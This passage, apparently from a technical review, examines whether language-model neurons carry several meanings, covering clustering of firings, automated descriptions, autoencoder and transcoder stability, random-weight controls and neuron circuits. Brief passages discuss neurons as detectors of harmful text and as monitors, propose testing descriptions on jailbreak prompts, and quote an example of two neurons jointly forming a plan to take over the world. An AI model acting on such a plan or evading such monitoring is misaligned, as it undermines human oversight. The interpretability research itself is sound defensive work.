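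Across four layers of each model, it found about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting improved the explanations everywhere:

| Model | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

With a correlation of 0.5, these explanations account for only a quarter of the variance in a neuron's activation. The main comparison holds the groups fixed and varies only the rewriting, so it shows that feedback improves the wording, but not that several explanations predict a neuron better than one. The agent also rewrites explanations to raise their score on held-out text, so a fair final score requires testing them on other texts that the agent never used.

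### Grouping by strength

How strongly a neuron fires may also separate its meanings. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested this with texts that already had labels, such as news articles marked as world, sports, business or science and technology. For each label they took the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a neuron's activations, and assigned the label the range

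$$[\mu-\tau\sigma,\ \mu+\tau\sigma]$$

where $\tau$ sets the width.

A neuron's activations for a given label were roughly normally distributed. Haider and colleagues report that the distributions for different labels had limited overlap in the neurons most active on those labels, and much more in other neurons and in early layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, neuron 2587 mostly responded to business news. Articles near the middle of its range of activations for business news covered topics such as earnings and acquisitions. Those near the bottom also involved world news, and those near the top involved technology.

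Even a small overlap can cause many errors. Suppose two labels have equally wide distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart. With $\tau=1$, the first label's range covers 68% of its own activations and 16% of the other label's. With $\tau=2$, these figures rise to 95% and 50%.

To test whether the ranges affect the model's behaviour, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one label by intervening only when a neuron's activation fell in that label's range. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the other labels than switching off the neurons (up to 14 points less in Llama). Some of the difference arises simply because the narrower intervention changes fewer activations. Intervening on equally many activations chosen at random would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right range.

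This result is hard to apply to polysemantic MLP neurons for two reasons. First, Haider and colleagues use "neuron" for a single entry in the hidden state that passes between layers, not for a hidden unit in an MLP. Second, they begin with a short list of labels. In ordinary text, hundreds of other subjects could produce an activation in the business range, so the range alone wouldn't identify the subject.

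### Whether co-active neurons add anything

None of these studies shows that grouping by co-active neurons improves on grouping by text or activation strength. Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM with methods that write one description, *NeuronScope* compares its full method mainly with the same method without rewriting, and Haider and colleagues compared activation ranges with whole neurons. The 50-neuron test by Shabalin and Piotrowski includes groups based on co-active neurons and on transcoders, but none based on text or activation strength.

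The text up to a token determines every activation at that token, so a perfect reader of the text would gain nothing from the neighbouring neurons. But neighbours could still predict new firings better than a particular summary of the text, such as PRISM's, because they reflect the model's state at one token, whereas the summary covers a whole excerpt. They might also reflect distinctions that the model makes but a separate text model doesn't.

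An experiment could fairly easily settle whether the co-active neurons help predict a firing's meaning once the text summary is known. People would label the meaning of a few thousand firings. Researchers would then train one classifier to predict the labels from the text summary and the firing's strength, and a second that also uses the co-active neurons. If the second classifier did no better on new firings, there would be little reason to use the co-active neurons for this purpose when the text is available.

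### Weak activations

Descriptions are usually based on strong firings, and they tend to fail on weaker ones. When Kopf and colleagues divided activations into quarters by strength, descriptions from the top quarter scored about as well as the original descriptions, and those from the lower quarters scored worse.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's sort tests, in which a judge matches excerpts to units, show a similar pattern in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Neurons score about as well as transcoder features on their strongest firings but worse across the whole range of activations.

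This doesn't necessarily mean that weak firings have their own meanings. Suppose a neuron responds to one concept, which is present at 0.1% of tokens and produces activations around 6, with a standard deviation of 1. At all other tokens, its activation is noise around 0 with the same standard deviation. If firing means an activation above 4, then 97% of the neuron's firings are on the concept. If the threshold is 2, only 4% are, even though the neuron still has only one meaning.

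Other weak firings occur in response to things loosely related to the neuron's main meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also fires weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Cammarata is wary of applying the same cutoff to every neuron, because neurons differ in how often and how strongly they naturally fire.

The comparison with transcoders also partly reflects a difference in cutoffs. Transcoder features that closely match a neuron typically fire about a third as often as the neuron, and the neuron's activation alone predicts their firing very well (median AUC at least 0.977). These features therefore behave much like the neuron with a stricter threshold, and their "whole range" leaves out many of the neuron's weaker firings. Applying the same threshold to both would show how much of the transcoder's advantage remains.

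### Whether weak activations matter to the model

Goodfire replies that weak activations have little effect. Its main evidence is the pruning test, in which removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen expert blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If weak activations have so little effect, descriptions can leave out most of them without missing much of what the model does.

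But pruning and the sort tests define "weak" differently. Pruning removes activations that are small compared with those of other neurons at the same token, while the sort tests sample activations that are small compared with the same neuron's other activations. Pruning could remove even the strongest firings of a neuron whose activations are usually small, and could keep many of the relatively weak firings of a neuron whose activations are large. The pruning result therefore doesn't show that the firings on which the sort tests went badly are unimportant.

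Tigges and colleagues consider the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's activations influential. In a million tokens, the top 3% alone is 30,000 activations. The clustering test in Gemma 3 4B used at most the 4,096 strongest firings of each pole, and PRISM writes each description from 20 excerpts, so a description could fit the strongest examples and still fail on much of the influential range.

The result is weaker in other models, and even in the same model when the always-active block is counted. According to inneratom-ai, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% for the same rise in error if all the active neurons are ranked together. Dense models have to keep a larger share. Even at 21.5%, the share for the largest Gemma 3 model, a layer with 10,240 neurons would have to keep about 2,200 of them at each token, far more than the 32 to 128 that Shabalin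 and Piotrowski usually count as active.

A direct test in Gemma 3 4B showed that a much smaller set of neurons isn't enough. Keeping only the strongest neurons changed the model's predictions substantially and produced a larger error in the layer's output than replacing that output with its average. When a single linear map was trained to correct the pruned output, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with transcoders, although the layer's output was still less accurate.

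The correction supports Goodfire's view in one important respect. The map receives only what the strong neurons write, so whatever it restores must be predictable from them. Weak activations clearly affect a dense model's output, but much of their effect on its predictions doesn't seem to depend on information that only they carry.

That conclusion applies to averages over ordinary text. If a model's average error is 2.0 (measured in natural logarithms), a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 per token, which would hardly matter if it were spread evenly. But if the whole rise fell on 1% of tokens, the error on each of them would increase by 5.8, making the right next token about 330 times less likely. A description that ignores weak activations could therefore work well for almost all text and fail badly on a few unusual inputs.

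### Dependence on the dataset

A neuron's description can depend heavily on the text used to produce it. In 2021, Bolukbasi and others found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, appeared to have one meaning when they looked at the examples that activated it most strongly in one corpus, and a different meaning when they used another corpus. Shone and Dunlap cite this dependence as one reason researchers moved away from neurons.

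A description can fail on new text simply because the mix of subjects has changed. In a collection of travel articles, the Colorado neuron's strongest firings might all be on text about Colorado, while in a collection of storm warnings they might nearly all be on text about tornadoes. A description based on either collection would then predict firings on new text from that collection but fail on text from the other. Most tests hold out part of the same corpus, so they can't detect this problem.

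A larger and more varied corpus reduces the risk, and 10 billion tokens should include both travel and storms. How well the descriptions work on unfamiliar text is a separate question. testingthewaters argued in November 2026 that the choice of prompts and documents is crucial, because a theory proves its worth by predicting what happens in new situations, not by explaining familiar ones. The post asks what data Goodfire used, and proposes tests on several kinds of unusual text:

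- prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn as it reads, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- random words and phrases strung together
- rare tokens and sequences known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other texts that receive special emphasis late in training
- jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and other malicious prompts

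The post also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. None of Goodfire's headline scores includes that comparison.

This argument supports further tests but doesn't show that the descriptions would fail them. The synthesis test goes beyond the corpus, since its texts are new and produce record activations. But those texts are written from the neuron's ordinary description, so they would be unlikely to reveal a second meaning that appeared only in jailbreaks.

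Some evidence suggests that descriptions remain useful on text that matters for safety. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by their strongest examples, their automated descriptions and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning (further training for a particular purpose) reuses functions that neurons already had. A description written for one version of a model may therefore still apply to the next.

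Descriptions that predicted every firing could still miss what neurons do together. Hindustan Times reports Neel Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. Accurate descriptions of the two neurons would not include the plan.

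## Whether the groups are produced by the method

A description can predict new firings even if the sorting procedure created the boundaries between a neuron's groups. Researchers can check whether it did by repeating the analysis with different arbitrary choices, or by applying it to a null model, which has no learned meaning.

### How the settings determine the number of groups

Suppose a neuron fires on six words, and the co-activation patterns for those words lie along a line, with "red" at 0, "scarlet" at 1, "blue" at 4, "navy" at 5, "clear" at 20 and "transparent" at 21. These positions are invented. If one merges the closest groups step by step, as O'Mahony and colleagues did, the result depends on the threshold (here an average distance between groups) at which merging stops:

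| Threshold | Groups |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Six separate words |
| Between 1 and 4 | Reds, blues, see-through |
| Between 4 and 18 | Colours, see-through |
| Above 18 | One group |

The neuron has six, three, two or one meanings depending on the threshold. The count stays at two over the widest range of thresholds, which is some reason to prefer two, but someone who cares about the difference between red and blue could reasonably choose three.

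K-means takes the number of groups as a setting instead. If it is set to return four groups here, it must split one of the three pairs. All three splits reduce the error equally, so the starting centres determine which pair it splits. Two runs that split different pairs score 0.42 on the chance-corrected stability measure, whereas two runs that find the three pairs score 1. Unstable groups can therefore be a sign that the researcher has asked for too many.

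The error can't reveal the right number by itself, because adding groups never has to increase it. It can even become very small when there are no groups at all. If firings are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line into $k$ equal segments accounts for a share

$$1-\frac{1}{k^2}$$

of the variance, which is 99.6% for 16 segments. Real co-activation patterns vary in thousands of dimensions, so the share would be much lower, but k-means would still return 16 groups.

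Language models can make arbitrary groups look meaningful. If a model has to say what 20 excerpts have in common, it will usually find something, and a phrase like "informational writing" fits a large part of the web. Scoring the phrase on new text catches the worst cases, but it misses a real theme that the clustering has split in two, because both halves will get accurate descriptions.

### Agreement between training runs

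Sparse autoencoders start from random weights, so one can train two on the same data and see whether they learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same text in the same order.

They paired the features in one dictionary one to one with features in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once for the directions features respond to and once for the directions features write. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

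Paulo and Belrose found that separately trained autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, they shared 30%. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller proportion of their features, and longer training increased the proportion. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of its features, shared more of them than the newer type, which keeps a fixed number active.

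Many of the unshared features are interpretable. One was described as "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and this description scored 0.865 in a detection test, even though the feature was almost unrelated to its partner in the other dictionary. A good description score therefore doesn't show that a second run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoders are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features it uses.

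There is a milder interpretation. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier findings that unstable features carry little signal and lie in small subspaces that do recur between runs. Two runs could agree on a subspace and describe it with different directions. Suppose one run describes a three-dimensional space with its three axes and another uses

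$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

The directions within each set are perpendicular, and either set can express every point in the space. But the highest cosine between directions from different sets is 0.67, so none of the three features would count as shared. In a case like this, the space is real, but the boundaries between meanings inside it depend on the run. A researcher who used the features to sort a neuron's firings could get different groups from each run.

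Ghosh and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. In one comparison on Gemma 2 2B, the reference was an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens of training, 2% of features closely matched the reference's, and after 50 million, 29% did. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the reference.

The choice of data also affected the descriptions. Selecting varied activations instead of random ones improved automated description scores in 79% of matched comparisons but made reconstruction worse, so a dictionary can become easier to describe but less faithful to the network.

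### What recurs in transcoders

For multi-neuron meanings, the important question is whether features that combine neurons recur across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had a feature whose input and output directions each matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.7. They used the same threshold to identify features that were close copies of a single neuron.

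| Features in the transcoder | Shared between runs | Shared and close to one neuron | Other shared features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

In the largest transcoder, about 91% of the neuron copies recurred, compared with about 1% of other features. Chance can't explain the matches, since two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar contrast in autoencoders trained on the layer's output, where 83% of features close to a neuron recurred, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

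They emphasise that most of the stable features are neuron copies and that widening the transcoder adds few new ones. But the number of stable features that are not neuron copies (last column) rises fivefold across the table, and at the largest size it exceeds the 10,240 neurons in the layer. Some of these features could be the multi-neuron meanings that the co-activation hypothesis predicts. Even if all of them were, they would explain little of what this transcoder does, because together they account for only about 3% of feature activity.

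The type of transcoder also matters. The ones in the table keep a fixed number of features active at each token, while in another type, called JumpReLU, each feature has its own learned threshold. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 that recurred but only 13,000 neuron copies, so at least 54,000 of the recurring features were not neuron copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they did not analyse these features or explain why there are so many. They also did not examine features that recur only approximately, which could belong to a continuous family with no natural boundaries.

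The case for stable multi-neuron meanings therefore remains open. The results for the first type suggest that such meanings are uncommon or that the training method rarely finds them, while the JumpReLU results are compatible with tens of thousands. Recurrence alone wouldn't settle this, because both runs use the same text and could learn the same regularity in it. It would help to check how many of the 54,000 features are close to combinations of a few neurons, and whether those neurons are active when the features are.

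### Features that stay near their starting values

Random starting weights also leave a visible trace in many features. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the weights of two transcoders with 262,000 features before training and compared them with the trained weights. The input directions of neuron copies had become almost perpendicular to their starting directions. For the other features, the median cosine with the starting direction was 0.48, and many features had a cosine above 0.8.

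A cosine of 0.48 means that the starting direction accounts for about 23% of the trained direction (0.48 squared). Training has changed most of a typical feature, so the feature is not simply random. But the part left from the random start differs between runs, which helps explain why so few of these features match. For a feature with a cosine of 0.8, the starting direction accounts for 64%, and any group of firings the feature picks out may depend a good deal on that starting direction.

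Here too the result depends on the training method. In the one JumpReLU transcoder whose starting weights were available, most of the active features moved far from those weights, including features that didn't resemble neurons. The features that stayed close to their starting weights were mainly ones that never fired.

Starting values can also make features look *more* like neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features at neuron directions, 92% of them had an input direction fairly close to a neuron's (a cosine above 0.5) after training, compared with 11% when they started at random directions. Training also reached the same loss sooner. The same data can therefore produce a dictionary that is organised around neurons or one that mostly isn't, so a resemblance between features and neurons isn't always independent evidence that neurons are the right units.

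The "red" features still need this check, because they come from an older transcoder that was trained at a different point in the network and not included in the comparison between runs. Retraining that transcoder from several seeds would show whether the combination of a "red" neuron, a colour neuron and some spelling neurons recurs. If it did, the example would be much stronger evidence for a multi-neuron meaning.

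### Networks with random weights

Structure that comes from the text or the network's architecture would recur in every run, so agreement between runs can't rule it out. Testing for it requires a network that has not learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights.

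Heap and colleagues used three random versions of the model. The first had the weights from before training began. For the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input and output. As a further control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of the embeddings, with new noise each time a token appeared.

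A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens were marked in excerpts. At the largest model size, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

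This is probably because a random network still passes on information about which token it received. An autoencoder can then find a feature for the word "red", and the description "the word red" will score well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, but in random networks most features stayed tied to one token or a few. A measure like this can detect learned structure that the description scores miss.

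The same problem could affect groups of firings. If the activity of a random network's neurons depends largely on the current token, k-means would sort a neuron's firings by token, and a judge could easily tell "red" from "display". Many of the clumps in the map of 5039⁺ consist of one word or a few related words, so their coherence alone is weak evidence of learned meanings. The neuron also fires on the Russian word for "red", which is stronger evidence because a network with random weights would be unlikely to respond similarly to a word and its translation.

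Heap and colleagues studied autoencoders on the residual stream, not groups of one neuron's firings, so they didn't directly test whether the method produces these groups. Their results mean that a researcher can't infer learned meaning from a high average description score, but they don't imply that a trained model's features are meaningless.

### A calibrated index for image networks

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, built null models into the measure itself. For each channel in two late stages of the image classifier ResNet-50, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and represented them with CLIP. They then sorted the patches with k-means, so their groups depend on what the patches look like and not on which other neurons are active. Each set of groups gets three scores:

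- $S$ measures how well separated the groups are.
- $Q$ measures how closely the groups correspond to the labelled classes of the images.
- $D$ measures how clearly each group matches one text prompt better than the next best.

They compare each score $X$ with its mean $\mu_X$ and standard deviation $\sigma_X$ under a null model, and multiply the results:

$$\hat X=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(X-\mu_X)/(\sigma_X+\epsilon)}},\qquad \mathrm{PSI}=\hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D$$

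Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A score at the level of chance becomes 0.5, so a channel at chance on all three has an index of 0.125. Gupta and Kumar report that the index separated real channels from null data with an AUC of 0.987 in the last stage and 0.940 in the stage before, and that index values were higher in the last stage.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the null data for $S$ contain the same groups as the original data. The null model rotates all the patch representations together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged, so $\hat S$ should come out near 0.5 for every channel. Gupta and Kumar instead report an AUC of 1.000 for $\hat S$ in the last stage. Either their code differs from the written procedure, or dividing by a tiny $\sigma_S$ magnified small differences between runs of k-means.

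A working null model is necessary here because $S$ can be high without any groups. It is the average over all patches of the silhouette

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is a patch's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. If points are spread evenly along a line and one cuts the line in half, the average silhouette is about 0.63, although the cut is arbitrary. The procedure also considers only two to five groups, so it never returns a single group. The finding that most high-scoring channels have two or three groups partly reflects that range.

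The null model for $Q$ shuffles the group labels. This tests whether the groups correspond to image classes, but CLIP tends to place pictures of the same class together anyway, so fifty random patches unrelated to the channel would probably pass too. $D$ scores each group separately, so two groups whose best match was "dog" could both score well, even though they would be poor evidence of two meanings.

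The rankings are also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the correlation between the two rankings of channels was only 0.42. Using a different text encoder for $D$ gave a correlation of 0.21.

They also tested the groups by editing images. For each of ten high-scoring channels, they replaced the patch that most activated it and measured the change in the channel's activation. A patch from the same group increased activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range. A patch from the channel's other group reduced it, as did a patch chosen for an unrelated channel. Putting a patch from the same group elsewhere in the image had almost no effect at the original position.

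So the groups capture something that affects the channel's activation. But if a channel responds to two kinds of input, a patch of the second kind should also activate it strongly, since patches in both groups were among its top 50. Perhaps the second kind activates the channel only in its usual surroundings, which the edit removed. Pasting a patch of the second kind into another image whose original patch belonged to the same group would test this.

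### Which methods have faced a null model

Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of modes. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, so there is little reason to expect it to have a meaning. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the finding that most neurons have one main mode would be weak evidence about neurons in particular. The paper's headline results don't include the outcome of this comparison, so the use of a baseline doesn't by itself show that the finding is specific to neurons.

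The other methods have faced very different tests:

| Way of forming groups | Null model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's text groups | Shuffled excerpts and randomly assigned descriptions | Passed for the descriptions, but not a test of the number of groups |
| Communities of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs appearing together only as often as chance predicts | Passed for every link, because the method requires it |
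| Sparse autoencoder features | Transformers with random weights | Often failed on description scores, but differed in how many tokens activate a feature |
| Polysemanticity index | Rotated patches, shuffled labels and mismatched prompts | Passed as reported, but the rotation test is uninformative |
| K-means on neighbouring neurons | None in the 50-neuron test, which compared it with transcoders | Untested |
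| PURE and *NeuronScope* | None in their main comparisons, which were with other methods or versions | Untested |

The k-means grouping has not been tested on randomly chosen tokens, though the test would be easy to run. Researchers could draw 4,096 tokens at random, regardless of which neurons fire on them, sort the layer's activity at those tokens into 16 groups, and give the judge the same task as before. If the judge again chose correctly about 93% of the time, the original score would mostly reflect differences that exist in any large set of tokens. Running the procedure on a copy of Gemma 3 4B with random weights would then show how much of the remaining difference depends on training.

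## Whether the model itself uses the distinction

Even if a grouping of a neuron's firings is stable, well described and better than any null model, the groups could still make no difference to what the model does. A given pole adds the same write vector to the residual stream whenever it fires, whether the text is about red things or transparent ones. Any difference in how the two kinds of firing affect the output must therefore come from what other neurons add or from how later layers process the result.

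### How addition can settle a meaning

Suppose pole A writes "red plus transparent" and pole B writes "red plus colour". Each concept that a pole writes raises the score of the matching word by 3, and the model converts scores into probabilities with the usual exponential rule. These numbers are invented, and so is the restriction to three possible words:

| Active poles | Score of "red" | Score of "transparent" | Score of "colour" | Probability of "red" |
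|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 49% |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 49% |
| A and B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 91% |

Each pole alone leaves two words tied, but together they favour "red", the only concept both write. This can happen even when both poles are ambiguous and neither responds to the other.

If we switch A off and leave B active, the probability of "red" falls from 91% to 49%, while the probability of "transparent" falls only from 4.5% to 2.4%. A wrote equal amounts of both, but in this context almost all of its effect is on "red". In a text where A fired alongside a pole that writes "transparent plus glass", switching A off would mainly affect "transparent". So a pole with a fixed write vector can have an output-side meaning that depends on which poles fire with it.

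The neighbour has to fire strongly enough. If B fires at a tenth of its usual strength, the probability of "red" is only 56%, but a record of which neurons were on would look the same as if B had fired at its usual strength.

A few neurons can do most of this work. Suppose that $k$ poles fire equally strongly, and that each writes one shared concept and one unrelated concept of its own. If all the concept directions are perpendicular, the cosine between the sum and the shared concept is

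$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{k+1}},$$

which is 0.71 for one pole, 0.82 for two and 0.89 for four. Further poles add little, which suits a hypothesis about small sets.

Later layers can also respond to the combination. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of the stream, so its gate could respond to what B writes and its second value to what A writes. If the gate value were 3 and the second value 2 when both poles fire, the neuron's activation would be about 6. It would be about zero if either pole did not fire.

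Researchers can tell these two mechanisms apart by switching the poles off separately and together. Let $M$ be the quantity of interest, with subscripts for the active poles. The interaction is

$$I=M_{AB}-M_A-M_B+M_{\text{neither}}.$$

For the score of "red" it is $6-3-3+0=0$, because the poles only add. For the later gated neuron it is $6-0-0+0=6$. The calculation should use scores because the same calculation on the probabilities gives 0.27, which comes entirely from the exponential rule.

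### What neurons actually write

The example assumes that a pole writes two unrelated concepts. In the first of two posts they published in November 2026 through Anthropic's Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap looked at how often this happens. They studied what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire.

They interpret write vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. As Popular Rationalism's *The Test That Knows It Is a Test* explains, the lens gives each word in the vocabulary a pattern of internal activity, averaged over many texts, that makes the model more likely to use the word later. A write vector that lies along the pattern for "John" therefore promotes "John". An older tool, the logit lens, translates internal activity straight into the output vocabulary to show which words the model is likely to output next.

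Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They tested their conclusions about neurons by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers.

This makes the output side easier to understand, because a neuron with unrelated inputs rarely passes the mixture on. It could happen in several ways, not all of which involve other neurons. A write vector may promote one thing that suits several kinds of input. A gated neuron may have a different meaning at each pole, in which case the sign of its activation shows which one applies. Neighbours are needed only if the write vector promotes several things and the rest of the stream determines which one counts. The J-lens averages over many texts, so it would probably list both concepts for a vector like A's. The low figure therefore suggests that such vectors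 are uncommon.

Uncommon vectors can still matter. If 64 neurons fired strongly in each of 32 layers, each token would have 2,048 strong firings, and 1% of those is about 20. Those 20 could still cause little trouble once the vectors are added together, because their unrelated concepts would mostly differ while the relevant concept accumulated. The 1% figure also depends on what counts as unrelated, which researchers already disagree about on the input side.

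### The "John" neuron

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama promotes "John" for both John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It shows how a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs without its neighbours having to distinguish between them. Shone and Dunlap report that the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it always subtracts its write vector. Someone who read the vector with the usual sign would get a list of words that the neuron suppresses.

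Swapping the neuron's activation between the two prompts could change only how much "John" it adds. An activation of −5 instead of −4 would add 25% more, but it would give the rest of the model no information about whether the text concerns the John from computing or the one from the Bible.

The model still needs that information, since "the Ripper" should follow "John" in one case and not in the other, but it can get the information from the prompt through attention and other neurons. The ambiguity is now in the word "John", which is ambiguous for human readers too.

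Grouping this neuron's firings by their neighbours would almost certainly produce a computing group and a religious group. A judge could easily tell the two apart, and both would probably recur in a second run. But the difference doesn't affect what the neuron contributes, so a method that counted the groups as two output-side meanings would be wrong, even though they reasonably describe what makes the neuron fire.

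The causal measure introduced earlier would be unreliable here, because the score of "John" may be almost the same on the two prompts. A better experiment would be to let the model write "John" in both cases, replace the activity of the neurons that fired alongside neuron 2760, and check whether the next word changes from "the" to something suitable for the Gospel. Repeating this with neuron 2760 switched off would show whether it contributes to the change, though this particular neuron is not expected to.

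### Addition across layers

Neurons in different layers can add to the same concept only if they write it in roughly the same direction. If "red" were one direction in layer 10 and an unrelated direction in layer 22, neurons that wrote "red" in those two layers would not reinforce each other. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons can reinforce each other across a large part of the network. A method that looks for neighbours only in the same layer could therefore miss some of the neurons that determine a meaning.

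They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. This makes it risky to rely on switching off one neuron at a time. Suppose five poles write "red", each with an unrelated concept of its own, using the invented scores above. Switching off one lowers the probability of "red" only from 99.997% to 99.95%. A researcher might conclude that the pole was irrelevant, when the other four had made up for its absence.

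### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal state to steer its behaviour. Every neuron has a built-in steering vector, called its write vector, and the context determines when and how strongly the neuron adds it.

A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons, and their write vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did. However, trained classifiers usually detected harmful text better than neurons did.

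One possible explanation is that neurons are more ambiguous in what activates them than in what they write. Using a neuron as a detector relies on its firing having a single cause, whereas steering adds its write vector directly, so it doesn't matter what else would have activated the neuron. This comparison is only suggestive, because detection and steering are different tasks with different competitors.

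A detector that requires two neurons to fire together could be much more precise than one that uses either alone. Suppose the "John" neuron fires on 1,000 passages about password cracking and 9,000 about the Bible. Another neuron, for computer security, fires on 900 of those password-cracking passages, 90 of the Bible passages and 100,000 passages about other topics. Password cracking then accounts for 10% of the passages on which the "John" neuron fires, about 1% of those on which the security neuron fires, and 91% of those on which both fire. These figures are invented, but the calculation would be easy to repeat with real neurons, and it would measure how useful co-active neurons are to someone monitoring a model.

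### Sparse circuits of neurons

Another way to find out what the model uses is to start from a behaviour and look for the neurons responsible for it. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

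For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They scored every neuron by how much its change between the two sentences affected the model's preference, and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then fixed all the other neurons at their average activations and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. Its faithfulness is

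$$F=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average preference for the right verb form, $M$ the intact model, $C$ the model with only the circuit free to vary, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything fixed. If the intact model preferred the right form by 5 units, the circuit by 4.8 and the fixed model by 0, the faithfulness would be 0.96. They also ran the opposite test, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else free, to see whether the preference disappeared.

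About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The model has almost 460,000 neurons, although this method counts a neuron separately at each token position.

Two changes made such small circuits possible. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the hidden units instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also adopted an attribution method called RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations before it assigns credit. RelP halves the credit that passes through each multiplication. For example, if a gated neuron has an activation of 6, and one upstream neuron supplies all of its gate value while another supplies all of its second value, each upstream neuron gets a score of 3 instead of 6, so the scores add up to the activation. The halving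 is a convention, but the final tests used the original model, so a bad convention would have produced a circuit that tested poorly.

These results show that small sets of neurons can matter jointly. They are weaker evidence that neurons resolve each other's meanings, because a neuron's score depends on how differently it fires on the two sentences in a pair. If a neuron fires equally on "The parent" and "The parents", its score is zero, however much the model relies on it. Fixing that neuron at its average then leaves its signal nearly unchanged. The circuit could therefore leave out an essential neuron, such as one that indicates that the text is an ordinary English sentence and so rules out other meanings of the neurons in the circuit.

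Arora and colleagues partly addressed this with another version that compared each activation with zero instead of with its value on the paired sentence, so a neuron could score highly even if it fired equally on both sentences. The main findings held. They also tried setting the excluded neurons to zero, which removes any constant signal but can put the model in a state it would never normally reach.

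All the sentences in this benchmark follow a few templates, so the neurons in the circuit had few chances to fire for their other meanings. A direct test would use pairs of sentences in which the same ambiguous neuron fires for different reasons, such as "red" in one and "transparent" in the other. The circuit for the difference between the outputs should then contain the neurons that separate the two meanings.

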